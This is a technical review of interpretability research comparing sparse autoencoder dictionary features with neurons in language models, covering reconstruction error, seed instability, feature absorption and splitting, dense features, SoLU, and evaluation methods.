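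Reconstruction error matters more when researchers trace a computation through many layers, and a short list of active features can then omit much of what produced the answer. One study traced influence through an 18-layer model using a transcoder with 10 million features that could each write to several layers. It kept the reconstruction errors as separate nodes, and about 39 percent of the influence ran through them. The share was 63 percent when each layer had its own transcoder and their combined size was the same.

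Explained variance can also be misleading in the other direction, because it can be high when an SAE reconstructs something unimportant. Shi and colleagues describe another case in which an ordinary SAE devoted 593 features to the neighbourhood of a single high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve both the output and later activations used two features for the same neighbourhood.

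Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right directions. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. A BatchTopK SAE explained 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200, where a direction counts as recovered if its best match has a cosine similarity above 0.8.

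They then made some directions much more common than others, as they are in real SAEs. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. The theorem that guarantees a unique sparse code does not apply here because twenty active directions are too many, but the TopK result shows that recovery was possible in the easier setting. Researchers studying real models have less information, because nobody knows the correct width or L0.

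### Different seeds, different features

If a dictionary listed the model's own features, training it twice should give much the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature of one SAE with one feature of the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

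By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with dictionaries of 131,072 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent. Wider dictionaries and higher k lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it.

Each run may find a different sample of features because the model has many more than one dictionary can hold. Paulo and Belrose's results with more seeds make it unlikely that these samples are simply random draws from a common pool. If they were, 58 percent of one SAE's features would be missing from a second SAE, but only 0.58⁸, or about 1 percent, would be missing from all of eight others. With nine SAEs, the actual figure was about 35 percent. Random draws would also overlap more as dictionaries grew, but the real dictionaries overlapped less. A pool with some features that are easy to find and many that are hard to find could still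 produce both results.

The unshared features are often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description scored 0.87 at distinguishing passages that activated the feature from passages that didn't. The closest counterpart in the other SAE had an unrelated description and a score of 0.56. A single run therefore misses meaningful features that a second run would find.

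Some of the instability comes from the SAE design. In GPT-2, SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies with smaller dictionaries of this kind had found over 90 percent of features in common. Bricken and colleagues, who also used the L1 design, compared dictionaries from two separately trained transformers. They matched each feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other with the most similar activations on the same text, and the median correlation was 0.72. They took this as evidence that features exist beyond a single model. Their test is looser, since several features can have the same best match and the directions don't have to agree. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

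### Splitting and absorption

The features also change with the dictionary's width. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one that responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 there were three: one responded more to letters, one responded more to digits, and one responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suggest that the model has clusters of closely related features, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. If so, splitting is harmless and the exact width matters less than it might seem. But the number of base64 features still depends on the width the researcher picks, at least until the dictionary has a feature for every member of the cluster.

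Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a more troublesome effect in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose one underlying feature never occurs without another, as the word "short" never occurs without the property of starting with S. Let the perpendicular unit vectors s and w be the directions for "starts with S" and "short". On the word "short", the activation vector is s + w. A dictionary with one unit for each direction needs two active units, and the code has an L1 norm of 2. If the second unit has the direction (s + w)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the vector perfectly by itself with an activation of √2, which lowers the L1 norm to about 1.41. The first unit must then stay off for "short", although it is on for other words that start with S.

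Chanin and colleagues produced this in a small experiment with four feature directions in 50 dimensions. When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, more general one, the specific feature's unit absorbed the general feature's direction, and the general feature's unit switched off whenever the specific feature was on.

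Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One unit responded to tokens that start with S but not to "short", which activated another unit instead. To locate the first-letter information, they trained a linear classifier, whose weights give a direction for "starts with S". The "short" unit's cosine similarity with this direction was only about a fifth of the main unit's, but the "short" unit was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the classifier's direction. Turning off the "short" unit made the model much worse at naming the first letter. Turning it off had no significant effect after they removed the classifier's direction from it.

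Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. It lowers L0, but it also makes the general unit a less reliable indicator of the concept it appears to represent.

A different training objective can reduce absorption. Matryoshka SAEs require the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the vector on its own, which encourages general units to stay on. Shi and colleagues report that this lowered the absorption rate on first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same L0 in Gemma 2 2B, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. SAEs can also fail in other ways when features are nested. None of Plascencia's 200 synthetic runs merged a nested pair, even when every feature belonged to such a pair, but most of the learned directions didn't closely match any true feature.

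### Dense features

Dense features, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens, seem to defeat the purpose of a sparse dictionary, and researchers have suspected that they are by-products of training. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense features from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other features, the new SAE learned dense features again. Dense features therefore depend on a particular part of the residual stream.

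Many of the features that fire often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so a quantity that varies between positive and negative needs two features, one for each sign. If the quantity is rarely close to zero, one of the two is active on most tokens. Their high firing rate is then due partly to the model and partly to the SAE's restriction to nonnegative activations.

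Sun and colleagues also found functions for some of these pairs. One controls how certain the model's predictions are. Removing it lowered the entropy of the predictions, an effect that mostly disappeared when the researchers fixed the scale of the final normalisation. Other pairs seem to track the current topic. When the researchers pushed the model towards one side of such a pair, an AI judge could usually match the new text to passages from the same document in which that side had been active. Only 2 to 5 percent of the judgements were unclear, compared with 53 to 80 percent when the passages came from other documents. These features may affect the text without having a fixed meaning, in which case a list of active features with one description each would misrepresent them.

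### Dictionaries for random networks

Good descriptions might also reflect the text instead of anything the model has learned. To test this, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of them. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote a description from examples, then used it to judge which highlighted tokens really activated the feature. In many settings, the trained and random models received similar scores, while a control that used random noise for embeddings scored near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models.

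A random network can preserve sparse structure already present in its input. If an activation vector is a sparse sum a = Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wa = (WD)z, which has the same sparse code z but different dictionary directions. Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations: this preservation, and random nonlinear layers making their inputs sparser.

They did find that features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Similarly, when Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and they could make little sense of the others. Training therefore adds structure that SAEs detect, but an average description score may not reflect it. Heap and colleagues draw the same limited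 conclusion, and don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what a model has learned.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they froze either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, called soft-frozen, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives results for an L0 of about 160. The editing test measures whether changing a code can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

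| SAE | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | about 0.6 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also came close on automated descriptions, with 0.88 against 0.90. But its directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction that starts at right angles to some useful direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point. A cosine of 0.6 is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions, whose directions or encoder weights are random, did clearly worse on both measures in the table.

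The fully frozen decoder matched the trained one on a different test, which uses a single feature to detect a concept such as positive sentiment. At an L0 of 225, both scored 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, one is likely to correlate with the concept by chance. However, Shi and colleagues report that a frozen decoder did much worse than trained ones when researchers used a few features to control how GPT-2 chooses between two names in a sentence. For chess models, SAEs recovered much more of the board from a trained network than from a random one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests and leave open whether SAEs find meaningful features.

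Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend SAEs on practical grounds. They accept that simpler methods often do better when the concept is known in advance. In a study of 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE codes did not outperform those trained on the original activations. But researchers have to name a concept before they can train a classifier for it, and an SAE can help them find concepts they hadn't thought to look for, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people will click on it. A dictionary can be useful even if another seed would have produced a different one, because researchers can test each candidate concept separately. The number of features active on a token is harder to defend as a fact about the model, since it depends on the SAE's width, sparsity setting and design.

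## Why the two counts can differ

Even in a layer with only two neurons, the number of active neurons can be higher or lower than the number of active dictionary features. Take a dictionary with the directions (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (0, 1), and allow only nonnegative weights, as SAEs do. The vector (1, 1) has both neurons on, but it is √2 times the first direction, so it needs only one dictionary feature. The vector (1, 0) has one neuron on. None of the three directions points the same way, so it needs two dictionary features, and two different pairs work:

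(1, 0) = 0.71 × (1, 1)/√2 + 0.71 × (1, −1)/√2

(1, 0) = 1.41 × (1, −1)/√2 + 1 × (0, 1)

These codes have L1 norms of 1.41 and 2.41, so an L1 penalty favours the one that uses (1, 1)/√2. It would favour that code even if the network had stored two features along (1, −1)/√2 and (0, 1) and both were present, because the activation vector is (1, 0) either way.

With two neurons, one active unit counts as sparse and two as dense. All four combinations occur:

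| Vector | Neurons on | Dictionary features on | When a larger layer has the same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | Each active feature lies along one neuron's axis |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | Each active feature involves many neurons |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | The dictionary has no direction along the active neuron's axis |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 2 | The vector has no short code in either |

The count of two for (1, 0) comes from the dictionary. Adding (1, 0) as a fourth direction would lower the count to one without changing the network.

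Training can produce similar arrangements. In one of their small networks, Elhage and colleagues found three features that shared two neurons. One feature used both neurons together, like (1, 1), and the other two pointed in opposite directions at right angles to it.

### Many neurons, few features

Suppose that k features are active on a token and that each touches m of a layer's n neurons, chosen at random and independently of the others. Suppose also that their contributions never cancel, so a neuron is on if at least one active feature touches it. A single feature misses a given neuron with probability 1 − m/n, and all k miss it with probability (1 − m/n)^k. The expected share of active neurons is therefore

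1 − (1 − m/n)^k

With n = 512, m = 27 and k = 10, about 42 percent of the neurons are active, or 214. A person could read through a list of ten features, but hardly one of 214 neurons. With 50 active features, the share of active neurons rises to 93 percent.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and one of the dictionary features they found responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 percent of those on which its activation is above 5. The feature's direction is a unit vector in which 27 of the 512 neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the activations lowered the probability the model gave to Arabic tokens, so the model uses this direction.

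No single neuron responds to Arabic script as specifically as the feature does. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic text among the 20 examples that activated them most. They found only one, and its top 20 contained one Arabic example and 18 English ones. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's, over about 40 million examples, responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. A researcher who inspected the neurons one at a time would have had little chance of discovering that the model represents Arabic script.

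The formula is only a rough guide to this layer. It overstates the number of active neurons because the feature's three largest coefficients are negative, and a negative coefficient can only reduce a ReLU neuron's activation from other features or from the SAE's constant term. Related features also have similar directions and tend to affect the same neurons, which lowers the number further. But the formula may also miss some active neurons, because m = 27 leaves out every coefficient below 0.1. The 27 larger ones might account for as little as 27 percent of the direction's squared length, and many of the remaining 485 neurons may be slightly active.

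Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic feature partly because it was easy to analyse, but its spread over many neurons seems to be typical. In a comment published with their paper, Neel Nanda describes a replication on a one-layer model with GELU neurons. Of the dictionary's directions, 4 percent were each explained well by a single neuron, and another 4 percent were each explained well by two to ten neurons. The other 92 percent were dense in the neuron basis. Nanda found this surprising because the kurtosis still showed that the neuron basis was privileged.

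A feature that involves many neurons is hard to trace through an MLP layer because each neuron applies its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda write in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE features are typically combinations of extremely many neurons, which can make the resulting circuits too large to handle. This was one of their reasons for using transcoders instead of SAEs.

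### Few neurons, several meanings

A short list of active neurons can also be misleading, because each neuron may stand for several things. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses Thorpe's 1989 example, in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make 16 items, which can be coded in several ways.

| Code | Neurons | Average number on | A neuron fires for |
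|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per coloured shape | 16 | 1 | One coloured shape |
| One neuron per colour and one per shape | 8 | 2 | One colour or one shape |
| Binary numbers in arbitrary order | 4 | 2 | Eight unrelated coloured shapes |

The eight-neuron and four-neuron codes have the same average L0, but the neurons have simple meanings only in the eight-neuron code. Each neuron in the four-neuron code responds to an arbitrary half of the items.

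Neurons can be polysemantic even when only one of them can be on at a time. Bricken and colleagues found this in models they trained with such one-hot activations. Superposition is impossible in these models because every activation vector lies along one neuron's axis, and the axes are at right angles.

Bricken and colleagues explain this with a small example. A model has a single neuron that is either on or off. The model's inputs fall into four equally common cases, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token.

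If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss there. On the other three quarters of inputs, it has to divide its prediction evenly among three tokens, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on both A and B, the model always has two candidates left, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. A neuron that never fired would leave a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

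The same reasoning applies to a larger one-hot layer with 5,120 equally common cases and 512 neurons, exactly one of which is on for each input. If every neuron covers ten cases, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. If 511 neurons cover one case each and the last neuron covers the rest, the loss is about 7.6, not far below the 8.5 of a model with no information. Giving every case its own neuron would bring the loss to zero, but that would take at least 5,120 neurons.

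This condition is hard for a language model to meet. In a one-hot layer of 512 neurons, the average neuron must be active on about 0.2 percent of tokens, a larger share than Arabic script makes up in the training data of Bricken and colleagues' model.

A dictionary trained on the same layer can't recover distinctions that are lost in the neuron activations. If one neuron is equally active on inputs A and B and every other neuron is off, the two activation vectors are identical, so a sparse autoencoder has to give them the same code. Both counts are then at their minimum of one, although the active unit has two meanings.

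### What the one-neuron argument assumes

The example assumes a cross-entropy loss, equally common and mutually exclusive cases, and a neuron that is either on or off.

Whether a dedicated neuron gives a lower loss than a shared one depends on how the loss is measured. Suppose the loss is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. A dedicated neuron that fires on A alone and a shared neuron that fires on both A and B then give the same loss, 0.5. If errors in the probability of A's token count double, the loss is 0.5 for the dedicated neuron and 0.625 for the shared one. Bricken and colleagues make the same point in general terms. But language models train on cross-entropy, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

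Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that small models could become more monosemantic without increasing the loss, depending on which local minimum training reached. According to Bricken and colleagues, later work on more realistic tasks suggested that this result was peculiar to the toy task. Squared error doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons, since Elhage and colleagues' toy models learned superposition when trained on it. SAEs are also trained on squared error, which is why Bricken and colleagues expect sparsity to help more in a dictionary than in the language model.

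Unequal frequencies can reverse the result even under cross-entropy. If A makes up half of the inputs and B, C and D a sixth each, firing on A alone gives a loss of 0.55, and firing on A and B gives 0.61. In general, a neuron that is on for a share q of inputs can lower the loss by at most

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

If a neuron fires on a fraction q of tokens, the entropy of whether it fires is highest at q = 1/2, where it is 0.69 nats. For a neuron that fires only on Arabic script, with q = 0.0013, it is about 0.01 nats. A neuron for one rare feature can therefore reduce the average loss only slightly, and it can reduce the loss more if it also represents other rare features.

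Real features don't always exclude one another, which limits how much they can share neurons. Four on-off neurons have 16 states, enough to represent 16 mutually exclusive features. If the 16 features could occur in any combination, the network would need 16 neurons to distinguish all 65,536 combinations. A neuron that fires for either of two features also can't show whether one or both are present. However, many features of text are nearly exclusive. A passage is usually in one language, and two independent rare features seldom coincide. Bricken and colleagues suggest that one neuron in their model responded to several languages because those languages rarely occur together.

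Allowing a neuron to have intermediate activations gives it even more room for several meanings. Let its activation a be 0 on A, 1 on B, 2 on C and 3 on D, and let the output layer give the four tokens these scores before the softmax:

0, 10a − 5, 20a − 20, 30a − 45

The correct token then always scores 5 more than the runner-up, and the loss is about 0.01. For example, at a = 2 the scores are 0, 15, 20 and 15, so C's token scores highest. A single neuron can identify all four cases, with three of them at different activation levels along the same axis. An ordinary SAE could reconstruct these activations perfectly with one dictionary feature whose activation is 1, 2 or 3. The calculation only shows that such a code is possible, and training may not produce it. But *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a related finding from Anthropic in January 2024 that forcing a one-layer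 transformer's activations to be sparse can lead it to use representations in which features aren't directions.

Neurons can also be polysemantic when this gives no advantage. Shi and colleagues describe models with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The random starting weights can still assign several features to one neuron, and a penalty that encourages sparse activations, or noise during training, can keep them there.

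Sometimes the computation itself calls for a mixture. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a four-neuron ReLU network trained to multiply two numbers. Since

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

the network can approximate the product with neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. If a researcher varied x and y separately, each neuron would seem to respond to two unrelated inputs. Yet there are only two input features, and x + y and x − y may be the more natural description of what the neurons compute.

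It is harder to establish how common such mixtures are in full-size models. The same post reports an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7 percent, captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations. An explanation could score poorly because the neuron is polysemantic, because GPT-4 missed a pattern, or because the pattern takes more than a short sentence to describe.

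### An activation function that favours single neurons

Before the one-hot experiments, researchers at Anthropic tried a gentler way of aligning features with neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function of the MLP layer with

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

The softmax turns the entries of x into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest entries. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature along one neuron's axis therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature that involves many neurons loses most of it.

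On its own, this change made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function restored performance to about the level of the ordinary models at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

Raters judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on the texts that activated each neuron most, and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to about 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42 percent with SoLU and 33 percent without, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 that could easily be chance.

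Some of the gain may have come from the additional LayerNorm rather than from SoLU. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but the usual activation function scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model.

The LayerNorm may also have restored superposition. It rescales each vector, so a feature that SoLU has shrunk can return to normal size when no strong neuron-aligned feature is present. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the loss of performance without the LayerNorm. If the model needs features that don't line up with neurons, it should perform worse when SoLU suppresses them and no LayerNorm restores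 them.

Counting active neurons in such a layer is misleading, because a cutoff on the SoLU activations would leave few active neurons, many with clear meanings, and would discard the small activations that carry the remaining features. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron's strongest activations can have a single meaning while its weaker ones do not. Their 60 percent is therefore better read as the share of neurons with one dominant meaning, which may also have others.

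### Rare features and active units

In the theory of superposition, "sparse" usually describes the underlying features, not the units that represent them. Elhage and colleagues define the sparsity of a feature in their toy models as the probability that it is absent from an input. This probability is a property of the data, and it affects how many neurons and how many dictionary features are active but doesn't determine either number.

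Suppose a layer with 512 neurons represents 4,000 underlying features. Each feature activates 27 neurons and is present on 0.25 percent of tokens, independently of the others. On average, ten features are present on a token, and by the same reasoning as before, about 41 percent of the neurons are on. A TopK SAE with k = 32 can have up to 32 dictionary features on, about three times the average number of underlying features present.

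The number of underlying features present at once depends on how many features the model has as well as how rare each one is. If each feature appears on one token in ten thousand, a model with a million features has an average of 100 present per token, while a model with ten thousand features has an average of one. Shi and colleagues therefore use separate symbols for the probability that a feature is present and the number of features present together.

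The rarity of features affects whether they share neurons. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues varied how often features were present in the input of a network with five neurons.

| Inputs on which each feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share features | Features on the shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent or more | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| About 20 to 50 percent | 3 | 2 | 3 |
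| 15 percent | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 percent | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Rarer features led to fewer clean neurons, so sparse data can make neurons harder to interpret. People often expect sparsity of any kind to make them easier to interpret.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses how features share dimensions in a model with quadratic activations, where each feature's capacity is the whole or fractional dimension it receives. Features share dimensions only when giving any one of them slightly more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount. Shi and colleagues add that sharing in this model requires features with a kurtosis above 3, the value for a Gaussian. A feature that is 1 or −1 equally often on a fraction p of inputs, and 0 on the rest, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing becomes possible when the feature is present on less than a third of inputs. This threshold applies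 to this model and not to networks in general.

The number of active dictionary features can also differ from the number of underlying features present, even when the reconstruction is good. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. A feature for "the" in physics texts adds one to the dictionary count, but it may correspond to one or two underlying features. The model may represent "the" and "physics" separately, in which case the SAE has merged two underlying features into one to lower its L1 penalty. Or the model may itself have a single feature for "the" in physics texts. Bricken and colleagues think this second explanation is at least partly true, because a combined feature allows sharper predictions. Separate features could only add their effects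 on the prediction, one favouring tokens that are likely after "the" and the other favouring tokens that are likely in physics, whereas a combined feature can favour the nouns that follow "the" in physics texts.

### When the counts coincide

The two counts are equal on every input if each dictionary direction lies along a different neuron's axis, the SAE adds no constant term, and the reconstruction is exact. Each active neuron then corresponds to one active feature. In the formula for the active share, this is close to the case m = 1, where k features turn on about k neurons when k is much smaller than n.

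Equal counts don't imply that the features match the neurons. The vector (1, 3) has two active neurons and two active dictionary features, but one of those features is (1, 1)/√2, which isn't the direction of either neuron. Average counts don't show this difference, so researchers also have to compare the directions.

The number of neurons counted for a feature also depends on the cutoff. A direction of length one can have at most 1/c² coefficients of size c or more, which allows 100 coefficients of at least 0.1 but only 11 of at least 0.3 and 4 of at least 0.5. For a feature that involves hundreds of neurons, the count can fall to a handful if researchers include only the strong contributors. The count of 27 neurons for the Arabic feature uses a cutoff of 0.1.

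Far fewer neurons can also matter for one behaviour than are active. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons can be as sparse a basis as SAEs, which is surprising if most dictionary features involve as many neurons as they did in Nanda's replication.

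## Experiments comparing neurons with dictionary features

Experiments can compare neurons with dictionary features by how easy single units are to understand or by how many units a behaviour depends on. The two comparisons can favour different kinds of unit. For example, a behaviour might depend on 20 neurons that each respond to unrelated kinds of text, or on 2,000 dictionary features that each have an obvious meaning. Early experiments mostly examined single units and favoured dictionaries. The strongest results for neurons are more recent and concern the number of units.

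### Scoring single units

Bricken and colleagues scored 162 units from their one-layer model for interpretability. The scorer, one of the researchers, did not know which units were neurons and which were dictionary features. The scorer looked at text from different intervals of each unit's activation range, 412 intervals in all, so weak activations counted as well as strong ones. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the scorer couldn't suggest anything the unit might represent. One of the model's neurons, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

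In an automated test, a language model wrote a description of each feature and neuron, then used the description to judge which output tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The neurons in these tests were a fair baseline because the dictionary came from the activations of the same 512 neurons. But those were the only MLP neurons in the model, whereas Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 (14,336 in each of its 32 layers). A network with so few neurons is more likely to use each one for several features, so the median of 0 may not carry over to larger models.

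Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, made a similar comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. To test whether the dictionary had merely rediscovered neurons, they first took a random sample from about a million dictionary features and measured the correlation between each feature's activation and that of every neuron in earlier layers. For 82 percent of the features, the highest correlation was 0.3 or lower, so the best-matching neuron accounted for at most 9 percent of the variance in the feature's activation. When they inspected features and their best-matching neurons by hand, they found almost no resemblance in meaning.

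Templeton and colleagues also inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features to check whether the neurons were still interpretable in their own way. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts and seemed much harder to interpret than the features. An automated comparison of 100 neurons with 100 features gave the same result, using Claude 3 Opus to write a description of each unit and then predict the unit's activations on new text from that description.

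This comparison is less direct than the one in the small model, because the dictionary came from the residual stream and the neurons came from MLP layers. A feature in the residual stream can combine contributions from many layers, so no single neuron has to correlate strongly with it. For example, ten neurons in ten layers might each contribute a little to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The low correlations show that single neurons couldn't replace this dictionary, but they don't show how a dictionary for one MLP layer would compare with that layer's neurons.

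### Strong and weak activations

Dictionary features, like the SoLU neurons, can look much cleaner if researchers examine only the text that activates them most. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and other transport infrastructure, but its weak activations include assembly instructions that explain which holes to put parts through. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to matter little, since the largest ones influence the model's behaviour most.

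An intruder test can measure how quickly a unit becomes harder to interpret as its activation weakens. A judge sees several passages that activate the unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't belong. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports the judge's accuracy at different levels of activation. Accuracy stayed high from the strongest activations to the weakest for the most interpretable group of dictionary features, but fell more sharply for the other groups. A test that uses only the strongest activations would miss this difference.

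Neurons seem to benefit even more than dictionary features from being tested only on their strongest activations. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's sorting tests, neurons did about as well as transcoder features on examples from the top of their activation range, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range. A researcher may therefore have little use for a dictionary when explaining only a neuron's strongest activations, but may still want one to explain all of them.

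The simplest way to use only the strong activations is to treat the MLP layer itself as a dictionary. A neuron's input weights and its column of W_down correspond to the encoder and decoder weights of a dictionary feature. Keeping the largest few activations on each token and setting the rest to zero gives a sparse code without further training.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) evaluated neurons in this way in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. The title's "keys" and "values" are the neurons' input and output weights. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, the study found that neurons with a threshold can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. These are the right neurons to compare, since they come from inside the MLP rather than from its output. But the threshold also removes the weak activations, where neurons do worst. The result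 supports using strongly active neurons as units of explanation, but it does not establish what the many smaller activations mean.

Benchmark scores also need their own baseline, since the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues scored almost as well as fully trained ones on automated descriptions. If neurons match a dictionary on such a test, one possible reason is that the test can't distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one.

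### Comparing whole distributions

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of top activations by using each unit's whole range of activations. It recorded the distribution of a unit's activations within each category of labelled texts, such as news stories about sport, business, science or world affairs. If a unit responds differently to each category, these distributions should barely overlap.

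For k categories, let fᵢ be the distribution of the unit's activation on category i, M the average of these distributions, and H the entropy in bits. The unit's separability score is

S = √[(H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every category and 1 if its distributions for different categories don't overlap. With two categories, a unit that is always either high or low scores 0.73 if it is high on 90 percent of texts in one category and 10 percent in the other. It scores 0.17 if the shares are 60 and 40 percent.

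The table gives the average score for units in Gemma 2 2B on five sets of labelled text. Fereidouni and colleagues tested dictionaries of two widths, each at two levels of sparsity.

| Units | Parts of speech | Named entities | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model coordinates | 0.343 | 0.308 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 |
| SAE, 16k wide, L0 of 285 | 0.425 | 0.511 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 |
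| SAE, 16k wide, L0 of 116 | 0.539 | 0.581 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 |
| SAE, 65k wide, L0 of 197 | 0.549 | 0.537 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 |
| SAE, 65k wide, L0 of 93 | 0.600 | 0.621 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 |

Every dictionary scores higher than the model's own coordinates, and at each width the sparser dictionary scores higher. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring rule, which gives a unit the maximum score of 1 if all its activations fall in one category. A unit that is active on only one text always meets this condition, whatever made it active. Sparser dictionaries have more rarely active units, so they can score higher under this rule without being easier to interpret.

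The score also doesn't measure whether a unit has a single meaning. A unit that responds to both tennis results and football transfer fees gets a perfect score on the news texts if these appear only in sports stories. A unit that responds only to the word "Monday" has one clear meaning, but it scores close to zero if the word is equally common in all four categories.

The main difficulty is that Fereidouni and colleagues define a neuron as one coordinate of a layer's hidden state, which in their intervention experiments is the residual stream after the last block. The architecture doesn't single out those coordinates, so there is little reason to expect them to have separate meanings. The results show that a dictionary separates the categories better than residual stream coordinates do, but not how it compares with MLP neurons.

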